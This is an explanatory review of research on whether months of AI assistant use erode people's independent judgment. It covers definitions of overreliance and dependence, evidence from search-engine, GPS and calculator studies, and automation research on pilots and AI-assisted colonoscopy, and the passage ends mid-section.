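# Measuring Whether AI Assistants Erode Users' Independent Judgment over Months of Use

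## What does it mean for judgment to erode, and what would count as evidence?

Many people consult an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude every day, often on matters they used to judge for themselves: whether an argument holds, what a symptom might mean, which of two job offers to take. Researchers in psychology, education, medicine and computer science want to know how months of this affect people's own judgment. A daily user may become worse at judging things alone, may stay as good as before but miss the improvement that practice would have brought, or may simply have a good tool and be no worse off, like a bookkeeper with a calculator. These outcomes are hard to tell apart because the work the user hands in can look equally good in all three.

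Research on measuring the erosion of judgment is at an early stage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of AI risks with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, found no agreed definition of human autonomy in interactions with AI and little research that follows people over time. It adds that it can be difficult to tell whether a change in how someone makes decisions is a short adjustment to a new tool or a lasting shift.

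### The parts of independent judgment

Independent judgment is a person's ability and readiness to form, check and withhold conclusions without the assistant. It does not require working everything out from scratch. Tanesini describes intellectual autonomy as forming, revising and sustaining beliefs in light of one's own reasons, and contrasts it with self-reliance. A patient who takes a doctor's advice for good reasons is still exercising independent judgment.

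Measuring judgment requires splitting it into four parts, since a person could lose one and keep the others. The most familiar is the ability to reach a sound conclusion from the evidence, which is roughly what examinations measure. Readiness to try and to check is separate, because someone may be able to spot an invented citation but never look for one. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, suggests counting how often people start checking without being prompted, and seeing whether they keep their position when they hear counter-arguments, though she treats both as hypotheses that need validation first.

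Accurate confidence is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Someone who feels 80% sure across a hundred questions should get about eighty right. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect AI assistance to harm this part of judgment in particular. In its example, a surgeon who stops operating altogether knows that the skill is fading, but one who operates with an AI assistant keeps seeing good results and may credit them to that fading skill. The fourth part is willingness to withhold an answer when the evidence does not settle the matter. A test that forces a choice on every question cannot measure it.

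### Performance with the assistant and without it

Aided performance is how well a person does a task while the assistant is available, and unaided performance is how well the same person does a comparable task without it. A removal test takes the assistant away after a period of use and measures unaided performance.

Psychologists had reason to separate performance from learning long before AI. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as the temporary fluctuations that can be measured during or just after training, and learning as the relatively permanent changes that support later recall and use in new situations. Either can change without the other. The paper describes a 1930 experiment in which Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found no food at the end until day 11, and until then made about as many errors as rats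 that never got any. Once food appeared, the group's errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had always been fed there, which showed that the group had been learning the maze even though its earlier behaviour gave no sign of it.

Macnamara and colleagues expect the reverse with AI. They imagine a trial that randomly assigns people to learn a task with or without a strong assistant. The assisted group improves quickly and pulls ahead. When the assistant is removed, that group may perform worse than the other, revealing a lack of skill that the quality of the joint work had hidden.

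Fan distinguishes the immediate output, *Y*, such as a finished essay, from unaided capability, which is *K*₀ at the start and *K*₁ after a period of use. The quantity of interest is the change in capability, Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀. A rise in *Y* does not show whether Δ*K* is positive or negative. Neither does a gap between aided and unaided scores at one moment, which may only show that the tool is useful. In class records that Fan reanalysed, students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than on supervised exams, but the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing.

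### Reliance, overreliance and dependence

Reliance means acting on the assistant's output, whether or not that is wise. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so a nurse may distrust a triage program but follow it because the hospital requires it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI, and they object to using simple agreement with the AI as the measure. When a system is nearly always right, a user who accepts everything will do well without judging anything, so the informative cases are those in which the advice is wrong.

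Overreliance is accepting an assistant's wrong output when the person could have noticed the error. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code despite having the expertise to do otherwise. A novice who accepts the same code is not overrelying in this sense, because they lack the expertise to judge it. Underreliance is the opposite error of rejecting correct advice.

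Epistemic dependence is needing the assistant to reach or trust a conclusion one could once reach alone. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly distinguish overreliance, a failure on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a standing pattern of substituting the machine for one's own judgment. Either can occur without the other. A lawyer who works unaided all year and then files one brief with a precedent the assistant invented has overrelied without being dependent. Someone who hands every household budget decision to an assistant that gets them all right may be deeply dependent without ever overrelying, and a researcher who counted only accepted errors would miss that dependence.

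Two older terms describe how people get into these positions. Cognitive offloading is using an external aid, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work of a task. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Macnamara and colleagues argue that complacency differs from lost skill because it ends when the system is gone. The person then has only their own skill to rely on, whatever its state.

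### When dependence is rational

Not all dependence should count as damage. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a rational person must often refuse to think for himself. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but had evidence for neither. His losing struggle with first-year calculus suggested that he might never be able to get the evidence for relativity.

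Hardwig holds that if person B has good reasons to believe that expert A has good reasons to believe something, then B is justified in believing it too, even if B could not follow A's evidence. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in a complex culture would be irrational, and the more the culture knew, the less rational its members would become. Anyone who tried to judge everything independently would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". Scientists also rely on one another in this way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, which reports a measurement that no one person could have made. Many of the 99 would not know how a given number in the paper was obtained.

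Hardwig himself states limits to the argument. A layman may refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. When experts disagree, the layman should suspend belief if possible. The chain of deference must also end with someone who has the evidence.

Those limits matter when the source is an AI assistant. Hardwig was writing about people whose training and standing others can vouch for. By his argument, a user is right to defer to an assistant only when there is good reason to think its answers to that kind of question are well founded, and finding that out takes some judgment, whether the user's or someone else's. If months of use eroded that judgment, the user would keep deferring after losing the grounds that made it rational.

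Matheson, in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, replies that Hardwig misunderstands autonomy. He describes a Maverick, who takes nobody's word for anything and so knows very little, and a Codependent, who defers on nearly everything, including whom to defer to. Neither has the kind of autonomy worth wanting. Matheson thinks a person with the virtue makes good decisions about when to rely on their own thinking and when to rely on other people's, inquires accordingly, and does so because they care about the truth. A person who sincerely tries to make these decisions well but makes them badly does not have the virtue.

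He also gives reasons to think for oneself even when a better-informed source is available. One is understanding, which nobody can hand over because it consists in seeing for oneself how the evidence supports the conclusion. Another is that experts' agreement is stronger evidence when they reach it separately, as when doctors arrive at the same diagnosis without consulting each other. By the same reasoning, agreement among doctors who all asked the same assistant is weaker evidence than it seems.

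Hardwig and Matheson disagree less than their exchange suggests. Hardwig allows that people can choose where to be independent, and Matheson's autonomous person defers a good deal. For measurement, both views imply that a fall in the number of questions someone answers alone is not in itself harm. It becomes harm if the person gets worse at choosing which questions to hand over, or can no longer handle the ones worth keeping. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that losing speed at mental arithmetic to calculators is less worrying, because the tool is reliable, the skill is narrow and the stakes are usually low. They think this reasoning doesn't apply to assistants, which still make mistakes and affect reasoning, writing and judgment all at once.

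### Erosion, forgone learning and carryover

Suppose a user scores 60 out of 100 on a test of judgment, taken without any assistant, both before starting to use one and after six months of daily use. A comparable person who did not use the assistant improves from 60 to 68 over the same months through ordinary practice. The user's score did not fall, but the user would have missed 8 points of improvement.

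Erosion is a lasting fall in unaided performance or judgment caused by using the assistant. Forgone learning is improvement that a person would have made without the assistant but did not make with it. The total effect of use is the user's change in score minus the non-user's. The table applies this calculation to a few invented cases, assuming that the two people are comparable and that the scores hold up on a later test.

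| User | Non-user | Effect of use | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 → 60 | 60 → 68 | −8 | 8 points forgone |
| 60 → 52 | 60 → 60 | −8 | 8 points eroded |
| 60 → 55 | 60 → 68 | −13 | 5 points eroded, 8 forgone |
| 60 → 57 | 60 → 57 | 0 | Both declined for some other reason |
| 60 → 72 | 60 → 68 | +4 | A benefit |

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with three terms: "deskilling", for losing a capability one already had; "never-skilling", for failing to develop one; and "mis-skilling", for learning a distorted skill by picking up the assistant's errors. A researcher who looked only at overall scores could easily miss mis-skilling, and would have to examine which mistakes people make.

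Whether erosion or forgone learning is the greater risk depends on how developed a person's capability in the subject already is. Fan separates people whose capability in a domain is largely formed from those in whom it is still forming, and notes that one person can be in both groups, like an experienced programmer learning an unfamiliar library. Erosion mainly concerns the first group, because they already have capability to lose. Forgone learning is the main risk for the second, and a before-and-after score alone cannot detect it.

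A carryover effect is a short-lived change in effort, expectation or fatigue just after the assistant is removed. Suppose the user takes the test the morning after losing access, feels put out, doesn't try very hard and scores 54. Two weeks later the score is 60 again. The 6-point drop was real, but it was a carryover effect rather than erosion. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1969 experiment by Stelmach that shows how fatigue can mislead in this way. People practised climbing a ladder, some with little rest and some with plenty. The group with little rest did worse throughout training but had caught up by a later test.

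Waiting before the test helps, but people also practice during two weeks without the assistant. If their performance recovers, their judgment may never have eroded, or it may have eroded and quickly returned. Several tests at set intervals are more informative than one, especially if some people get no practice in between.

### What counts as evidence

The 68 in the example is the hardest number to estimate. Nobody can observe the same person over the same six months both with and without an assistant, so the estimate has to come from other people. The less similar the groups are, the less reliable the comparison is. People who choose to use an assistant heavily may be busier, weaker at the task or keener on technology than others, and any of these differences could affect their scores. Comparisons over time have the same problem. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors found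 fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after AI arrived in their clinics. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports critics' reply that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

Randomization is the standard remedy. Researchers decide at random who gets the assistant, so the groups differ at the outset only by chance, and large chance differences are less likely in larger groups. Any later gap beyond what chance would produce is then due to the assignment. Fan cautions that randomizing access does not randomize how people use the assistant. If students who asked for explanations do better afterwards than those who asked for answers, they may simply have been stronger students to begin with.

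To compare results from tests with different scales, researchers use the effect size *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). If the 8-point gap were the average gap between two groups, and scores had a standard deviation of 16, *d* would be 0.5. If the scores also followed a bell curve, the average non-user would outscore about 69% of the users. With a standard deviation of 40, *d* would be 0.2, and the average non-user would outscore about 58% of the users.

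Removal tests are expensive and users dislike them, so researchers often settle for a proxy, an easily observed measure that stands in for something hard to observe. One possible proxy is how often a user double-checks answers. A proxy's value depends on its criterion validity, meaning how well it predicts the outcome it stands for, here unaided performance or judgment. A proxy can be precise, cheap and plausible and still have no criterion validity. For example, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) uses the term skill erosion for a drop in people's confidence that they could solve difficult problems alone. The drop might be skill erosion, but it might equally be people finding out how hard the problems are, in which case their confidence has become more accurate and one part of their judgment has improved.

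The evidence must show that using the assistant caused a lasting change in people's unaided judgment, relative to a comparison group. The same standard applies to claims that assistants sharpen people's thinking, which also require testing people without the assistant and comparing them with a group that never had it.

Fan states in advance what would persuade her of harm or benefit. Evidence of harm would be that people who leave most of the generating and checking to the assistant later do worse unaided, on delayed tests and on unfamiliar problems, and that heavier use goes with a larger deficit. The pattern would also have to hold after controlling for who chooses to use the tool that way, recur at other sites, and agree with experiments that randomly assign the type of assistance. Evidence of benefit would be that people who do the thinking themselves perform as well or better unaided,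 and also save time. She expects a mixture, with effects that differ by task, expertise, and how the work is divided, so an average close to zero could hide losses in one group and gains in another.

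## What did search engines, satellite navigation and calculators do to their users' abilities?

Long before AI assistants, people used search engines to look up facts instead of remembering them, satellite navigation to find their way, and calculators to do arithmetic. Researchers have good evidence that people remember less of what they expect a device to store. There is much less evidence that their underlying abilities decline, and studies of calculators in schools mostly found the opposite.

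### Why people hand over mental work

In *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), Risko and Gilbert give the standard account of how people choose between doing a task mentally and using something outside the head. They count even tilting one's head to read a sideways label as offloading. In their account, the choice depends on how much effort each option takes, how accurate each is likely to be, and how much the person trusts their own memory. People's beliefs about these things may be wrong, so someone who underrates their memory will write down things they would have remembered anyway.

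*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) directly varied how much effort offloading took. In the study, 172 students copied 20 patterns of 12 pictures each on a tablet. The original and the copy were never visible together, so students could either memorize several pictures at each look or offload by going back to the original more often. For half the students, the original took two seconds to open. These students offloaded less and did worse at the copying, but they did better on a surprise test at the end, which required everyone to rebuild the patterns from memory.

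In another experiment, the students knew a memory test was coming and could copy however they liked. Those who offloaded more still remembered less. But when the researchers forced students to offload as much as possible, those who knew about the test, and so intended to learn, made up for almost all of the memory loss.

How much people offload also depends on their existing abilities. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* used a similar copying task and found that people with a lower short-term memory capacity went back to the original more often. The correlation was −0.27 among 59 people in one session and −0.40 among 57 in another, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Heavy use of an aid can therefore result from weaker ability rather than cause it.

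### The "Google effect" and its replications

*Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) is the source of the best-known claim about search engines and memory. Its four experiments tested different things, and some have held up better than others.

One experiment by Sparrow and her colleagues tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. Students answered a block of easy or hard trivia questions, then named the color of words on a screen while holding a six-digit number in mind. In this test, called a modified Stroop task, people respond more slowly to a word whose subject is already on their mind, because its meaning distracts them from its color. After hard questions, the students responded more slowly to computer words such as "browser" than to general words such as "piano". The researchers concluded that not knowing an answer had brought the internet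 to mind.

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated this experiment as one of 21 replications. The effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.37 in the original study but 0.05 among 234 new participants, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The replication had about an 81% chance of detecting an effect half the original size. Sparrow's team did not respond to requests for materials beforehand, but pointed out afterwards that the original students had memorized a new number for every word, whereas the replication used the same number throughout. Camerer and colleagues thought this explanation implausible but could not rule it out.

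Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, then tried again with Sparrow's corrections. He gave participants a new number for each word, showed no word twice, and replaced dated terms with ones that 31 other people had rated as bringing the internet to mind. In the 89 participants he analyzed, responses after hard questions averaged 821 milliseconds for internet words and 825 for other words. The data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

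Hesselmann also found that the original analysis based its main result on four words (Google, Yahoo, Target and Nike), with each student's response time for a word taken from a single trial. The 2011 paper gave no clear reason for choosing those four. With so little data per person, an effect could easily appear by chance in some handful of words.

People may still think of the internet when they are stuck. When Hesselmann asked participants, 73% of those who answered said they would normally look up a hard question online. The color-naming task did not detect this, so a researcher could not use it as a proxy for dependence on search.

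Neither replication repeated the other three experiments, which were about memory for saved information. In one, people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, for example that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half the participants believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. The second group later recalled more statements. In a variation, students were told after each statement whether the computer had saved it, and they were better at spotting altered wording in the statements they believed it had erased.

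In the remaining experiment, the computer put the statements into six folders with names such as "Facts" and "Items". Students recalled the right folder for about half the statements but could write down only about a quarter of the statements. Many people took this as proof that we now remember where to find things instead of the things themselves, but the two tests were not equally hard. Students had to write down the statements unprompted, whereas the question about the folder reminded them of the statement, and a random guess would be right one time in six.

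Later studies give more support to the finding that people remember saved information less well. Schooler and Storm (2021) replicated it, but only when people had reason to think the saving was reliable. Grinschgl and colleagues describe a related experiment in which people studied word lists under the same conditions but remembered fewer words if they expected to have the list later. Both results fit Risko and Gilbert's account, since people put less effort into remembering information they trust will be stored elsewhere.

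The internet may have little to do with this effect. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that the 2011 study did not involve the internet, and that statements written in a notebook might have produced similar results. Sparrow and her colleagues also did not test whether anyone had become worse at remembering in general. Someone who forgets the ostrich statement because the computer has it may still have a good memory and have used it for something else.

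Gong and Yang (2024), in the meta-analysis *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles with 30,889 participants and reported a moderate average effect. This average is hard to interpret because the separate effects ranged from *d* = −0.85 to *d* = 4.38, and the studies included one on video analysis with tablets in physics classes and another on reading from a screen rather than paper. Gong and Yang also conclude that North Americans are more susceptible than people elsewhere, based on a coefficient of −1.04. Since positive values stand for stronger Google effects, a negative coefficient would ordinarily mean a weaker effect there. The meta-analysis shows that many researchers have found some effect, but its average should not be used to estimate how much memory people lose by searching.

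### More searching and more confidence

Storm, Stone and Benjamin (2017) tested whether looking something up makes people more inclined to look up the next thing. Some participants answered difficult trivia questions with Google, and others answered from memory. Everyone then received easier questions and could choose whether to use Google. The participants who had started with Google used it more often, and 30% of them did not try to answer even one easy question from memory. The general pattern appeared in three experiments.

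This is better evidence of cause than a correlation between memory and searching, because the experimenters decided who used Google at the start. It also bears on judgment more directly than the recall studies do, because judgment includes a readiness to try. But the later questions came in the same session, so the result may be a carryover effect, with participants simply continuing what they had been doing. They may have been as ready as anyone to use their memory the next morning.

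Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, tested how searching online affects people's confidence in their own knowledge. In a typical experiment of the nine, some participants searched online for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zipper works. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, though they had learned nothing about those subjects from searching.

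The searchers seemed to believe that the knowledge was in their heads, rather than counting the internet as part of what they knew. When the researchers showed participants brain scans with different levels of activity and asked which would best match their own brain while they answered, the searchers picked more active brains. Gong and Yang also found a large average effect (*d* = 0.91) in the studies they grouped under confidence in one's own thinking and memory, though the plausible range was wide, from 0.23 to 1.59.

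If months of AI use had the same effect, people would become overconfident without losing knowledge or skill. They would still get as many questions right as before, but would check less often and ask for help too late. A test that recorded only right and wrong answers would not detect this change.

### Satellite navigation

Navigating resembles judgment more than recalling trivia does, because a driver has to work out what to do at each junction. In several earlier experiments, people who followed a route with GPS learned less about it than people who traveled it with a map or without any aid. Those results concern learning about a single route. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) examined whether GPS also harms the ability to navigate.

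Researchers studied 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. Interviewers estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use from detailed questions about how much they used it and how this had changed over the years. The drivers then navigated virtual mazes without aid.

In one maze, twelve paths led from a central platform into a landscape with mountains, trees and pyramids. The drivers saw the paths two at a time and learned which path in each pair had an object at the end. They could learn where that path lay in relation to the landmarks, or they could learn a rule such as "go left when I see the pyramids". Both methods work until the experimenters pair the paths differently. People who follow the rule then choose the wrong path, while those who know where the paths lie still choose correctly. The test therefore detects a difference in understanding that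 could be missed in the drivers' scores during learning. A test of judgment could similarly change a familiar problem so that a memorized answer no longer fits.

Drivers with more lifetime GPS use had worse spatial memory when they navigated without it. This may be because people who get lost easily are more likely to buy a GPS. Dahmani and Bohbot respond that feeling they had a poor sense of direction was not what led the heavier users to use GPS more. That is some evidence against this explanation, but people can misjudge their sense of direction. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, distinguish self-rated from measured navigation ability and note that little research relates either to how people use GPS.

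About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 drivers back, and 13 came. Spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more in the meantime. This finding comes closest of any on these older tools to erosion as defined earlier, because it compares the same people's unaided performance years apart.

However, thirteen people is a very small sample. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the study could detect only a strong relation, and any relation it did detect is likely to look stronger than it is. An observed correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from below 0.1 to almost 0.9. The researchers had not planned the follow-up, they measured many aspects of navigation, and the drivers decided for themselves how much to use GPS. The result is a good reason to run a larger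 study, but it doesn't show how much navigation ability people lose from a year of GPS use, or whether they lose any.

### Calculators

There is much more research on calculators, and it is more reassuring. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 research reports on calculators in schools. In most grades, students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching became better at paper-and-pencil mathematics than students who did not, in both routine exercises and problem solving. The exception was fourth grade, when children are about nine or ten, where sustained calculator use appeared to hold back the basic skills of average students.

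Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies and found that students' skills improved when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. When students were tested without calculators, the results were mixed, but calculator use did not hinder the development of their skills. The results without calculators matter more for the question of erosion because they measure what students can do once the tool is removed.

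One reason calculators didn't do more damage is probably that teachers kept teaching. The children in these studies still practiced by hand, and someone checked whether they understood the work. A student using a calculator also has to decide what to add or divide in a word problem, and a student who decides wrongly gets a wrong answer. An AI assistant can solve the whole problem, so the student need not make that decision.

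The fourth-grade result may be chance, since it is one grade among many. But it fits the expectation that forgone learning is the main risk while a skill is still forming, because fourth graders are still learning the operations a calculator performs.

The findings come from classrooms, so they don't show how decades of calculator use affect adults, many of whom have surely become slower at long division.

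### What carries over to AI assistants

The best-supported finding is that people commit less information to memory when they trust a device to store it. This probably applies to AI assistants too, since users can ask for the same answer again. Forgetting a fact does little harm if one can find it again. But someone who asks an assistant whether an argument is sound skips evaluating it themselves, and retrieving that verdict later won't help them judge a different argument. They may lose practice at evaluating arguments, which experiments on trivia statements do not measure.

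GPS and calculators are closer comparisons because they replace a procedure instead of a stored fact, and the evidence on them points in opposite directions. This may be entirely because one body of evidence is better than the other. It may also matter that teachers made students with calculators practice, while nobody made drivers with GPS do so. If so, an assistant built into a course by a teacher might do little harm or even some good, while the same assistant used by an office worker might slowly replace practice that no one else is providing. Studies of pilots and doctors who work with automation test this more directly.

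The experiments on copying, saving and searching are also limited because they measured effects within a single session, often within an hour. They show how people divide up mental work in the moment, and some of the effects may disappear by the next day. Dahmani and Bohbot's small follow-up covers years, but none of the search-engine experiments shows a lasting decline in people's ability to remember.

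The wider literature does not fill the gap. For *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) gathered 937 papers, selecting only those that investigated, documented or theorized harm. The review is a useful catalogue of possible harms, but they acknowledge that it cannot be used to judge whether digital technology is harmful on balance. They describe the effects on memory as typically small, even though they selected for papers on harm. Only 21 of the 584 empirical papers were about recent AI tools, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports.

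Some newer research examines how people offload instead of how much. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes dependent offloading, in which a person lets the AI do the core thinking and accepts the result, from autonomous offloading, in which a person uses the AI's suggestions as a starting point for their own thinking. The study surveyed 589 students and early-career workers in China three times over four weeks and found that the two habits were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08), so the same person can have both.

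People who reported more dependent offloading at the start rated their independent judgment lower four weeks later (−0.30), and people who reported more autonomous offloading rated it slightly higher (0.14). Both kinds of offloading had the same correlation (0.22) with finding AI helpful in the short run. If the pattern is real, users can't tell from how useful the assistant feels whether the way they use it will weaken their independent judgment.

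The survey cannot show that dependent offloading weakens judgment. Zhu and colleagues did not measure judgment at the start, so people who already doubted their judgment may have been more likely to let the AI think for them. They also measured only people's opinions of their own judgment, and the search experiments give reason to distrust such opinions after people use a tool. The distinction is still useful because it matches the copying experiments, where people who offloaded in order to learn lost little. It also suggests that counting hours of AI use would mix habits with opposite effects.

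The older research also provides measures that might serve as proxies for a person's judgment. Recall is the easiest to score, but people may forget an assistant's answer because they sensibly expect to have it again, and may reason as well as ever. Whether people choose to look something up is a closer proxy, because it shows whether they still try for themselves. However, people with weaker memories look things up more to begin with, and asking for help with a question one would get wrong is good judgment. The choice becomes informative when the researcher also knows whether the person could have answered alone, for instance from a test of similar questions without the assistant.

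Self-assessed ability is the proxy most likely to mislead, because using a search engine can raise it without adding any knowledge. Someone who has become worse at judging things alone might report feeling more capable. Self-ratings are more useful when the same people also answer the questions unaided, so that researchers can measure the gap between expected and actual performance.

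## What does automation research show about inattention and lost skill?

Pilots have flown with automation for decades, and many doctors now use software that marks suspicious spots on a screen. Research on both groups concerns two problems that people often treat as one: users may check poorly while the aid is running, and they may lose the skill to work without it. A pilot can have either problem without the other. For example, one who hardly looks at the instruments while the autopilot is on may still fly well by hand. Researchers therefore have to measure inattention with the aid on and lost skill with it off.

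### Missing what the machine misses

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence that automation complacency harms performance. Volunteers in a flight simulation had to steer and manage fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The volunteers had to catch any malfunctions the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and rose and fell for others.

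After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system were much worse at catching its failures than people with the erratic one. When watching the system was the only task, volunteers caught failures very efficiently, however steady the system was. So people could spot malfunctions if they looked, but they stopped looking when other work needed their attention and they had no reason to worry about the system. A busy person with an AI assistant that is nearly always right is in much the same position. Since complacency can set in within one session, a researcher who finds that long-term users rarely check answers can't assume that this habit took months to develop.

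Automation bias is the related tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only the instruments did better.

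Skitka and her colleagues divided the aided students' mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. Students made the first kind when they missed a problem because the aid did not mention it, and the second when they followed the aid's recommendation although the instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. Someone who asks an AI assistant to review a lease could make both errors, by overlooking an unfair clause that the assistant did not mention and by striking out a harmless one that it objected to. A test that included only bad recommendations would not detect errors of omission.

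Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots of highly automated aircraft flight scenarios in which they could make both errors. Trying to make some of the pilots feel more accountable for the outcome had no significant effect. But pilots who felt accountable regardless of this attempt double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, perhaps because careful people also tend to feel responsible. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing confirming signs that had never appeared, so a survey that asks people whether they checked may get sincere but wrong answers.

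Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for attention, and it affects experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not eliminate it, and instructions do not prevent automation bias. If the same holds for AI assistants, experience alone may not rid users of either problem.

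### How much checking is enough?

Researchers measure complacency by counting the failures people miss, or by recording how often people look at the raw data behind the aid's output. They can record these looks with an eye tracker, or by hiding each reading behind a button and logging each press.

Neither count proves that someone is complacent, because checking a reliable system less may be sensible. Moray and Inagaki made this objection in 2000, arguing that even a person who checks at the ideal rate will miss some failures. Suppose an assistant gives one wrong answer in 200, and each answer takes a minute to check. Checking every answer then takes 200 minutes for each error found, which is worthwhile if an uncaught error takes ten hours to fix, but not if it takes one. In the one-hour case, a user who checks a random tenth of the answers will miss about 90% of the errors and still spend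 more time checking than the checks save.

Before calling someone complacent, then, a researcher needs to know how much checking the task warrants. That depends on how often the aid is wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how much time and effort a check takes. The researcher also needs to know which answers the user checks. A user who checks few answers, but picks the ones where the assistant is weak or a mistake would do serious harm, is using good judgment about when to defer.

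Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" because it can misidentify the cause of an error and so lead to the wrong remedy. A doctor who misses a tumor that the software failed to mark may have trusted the software too much, or may have searched carefully and would have missed the tumor anyway. Training in vigilance would not help in the second case. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by measuring how often similar doctors miss the same tumor without the software.

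### Pilots and accountants without their automation

Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand, mostly without trouble, even if they said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognizing a failed instrument. Their performance on these tasks varied with how often their thoughts wandered from the flight while the automation was on.

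This is discouraging for users of AI assistants, which take over thinking rather than manual work. However, Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so some may never have been good at the tasks they found hard.

In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator, and recent flying practice predicted their precision better than total experience or time since flight school. The study compared different pilots at one point in time, so it shows more about the value of practice than about how automation affected any individual. It suggests that a study of AI users should record when each person last did the task alone, as well as how long they have had the assistant.

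Office workers can forget procedures too. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study, co-written by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. After they lost the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. This is closer to erosion than anything in the pilot studies, though forgetting a procedure is different from judging badly.

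### Colonoscopy before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

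Between November 25 and December 14, 2021, four Polish centers introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a randomized trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues reviewed diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI from September 8, 2021 to March 9, 2022, about three months before the software arrived and three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each center after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

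The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before the AI software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

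Detection fell at all four centers. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but they were too rare for the study to detect a modest difference.

Even if the software caused the drop, it is unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. They used AI on some days and worked without it on others, and may have made less effort on the days without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without the AI. That would make the drop a carryover effect rather than erosion. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may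 have changed their habits instead.

### What else changed that winter

The drop may also have had nothing to do with AI. The data come from a randomized trial, but this comparison is not randomized. Once the software arrived, the trial varied by date whether a patient had AI, but it did not randomly assign patients to autumn 2021 or the following winter.

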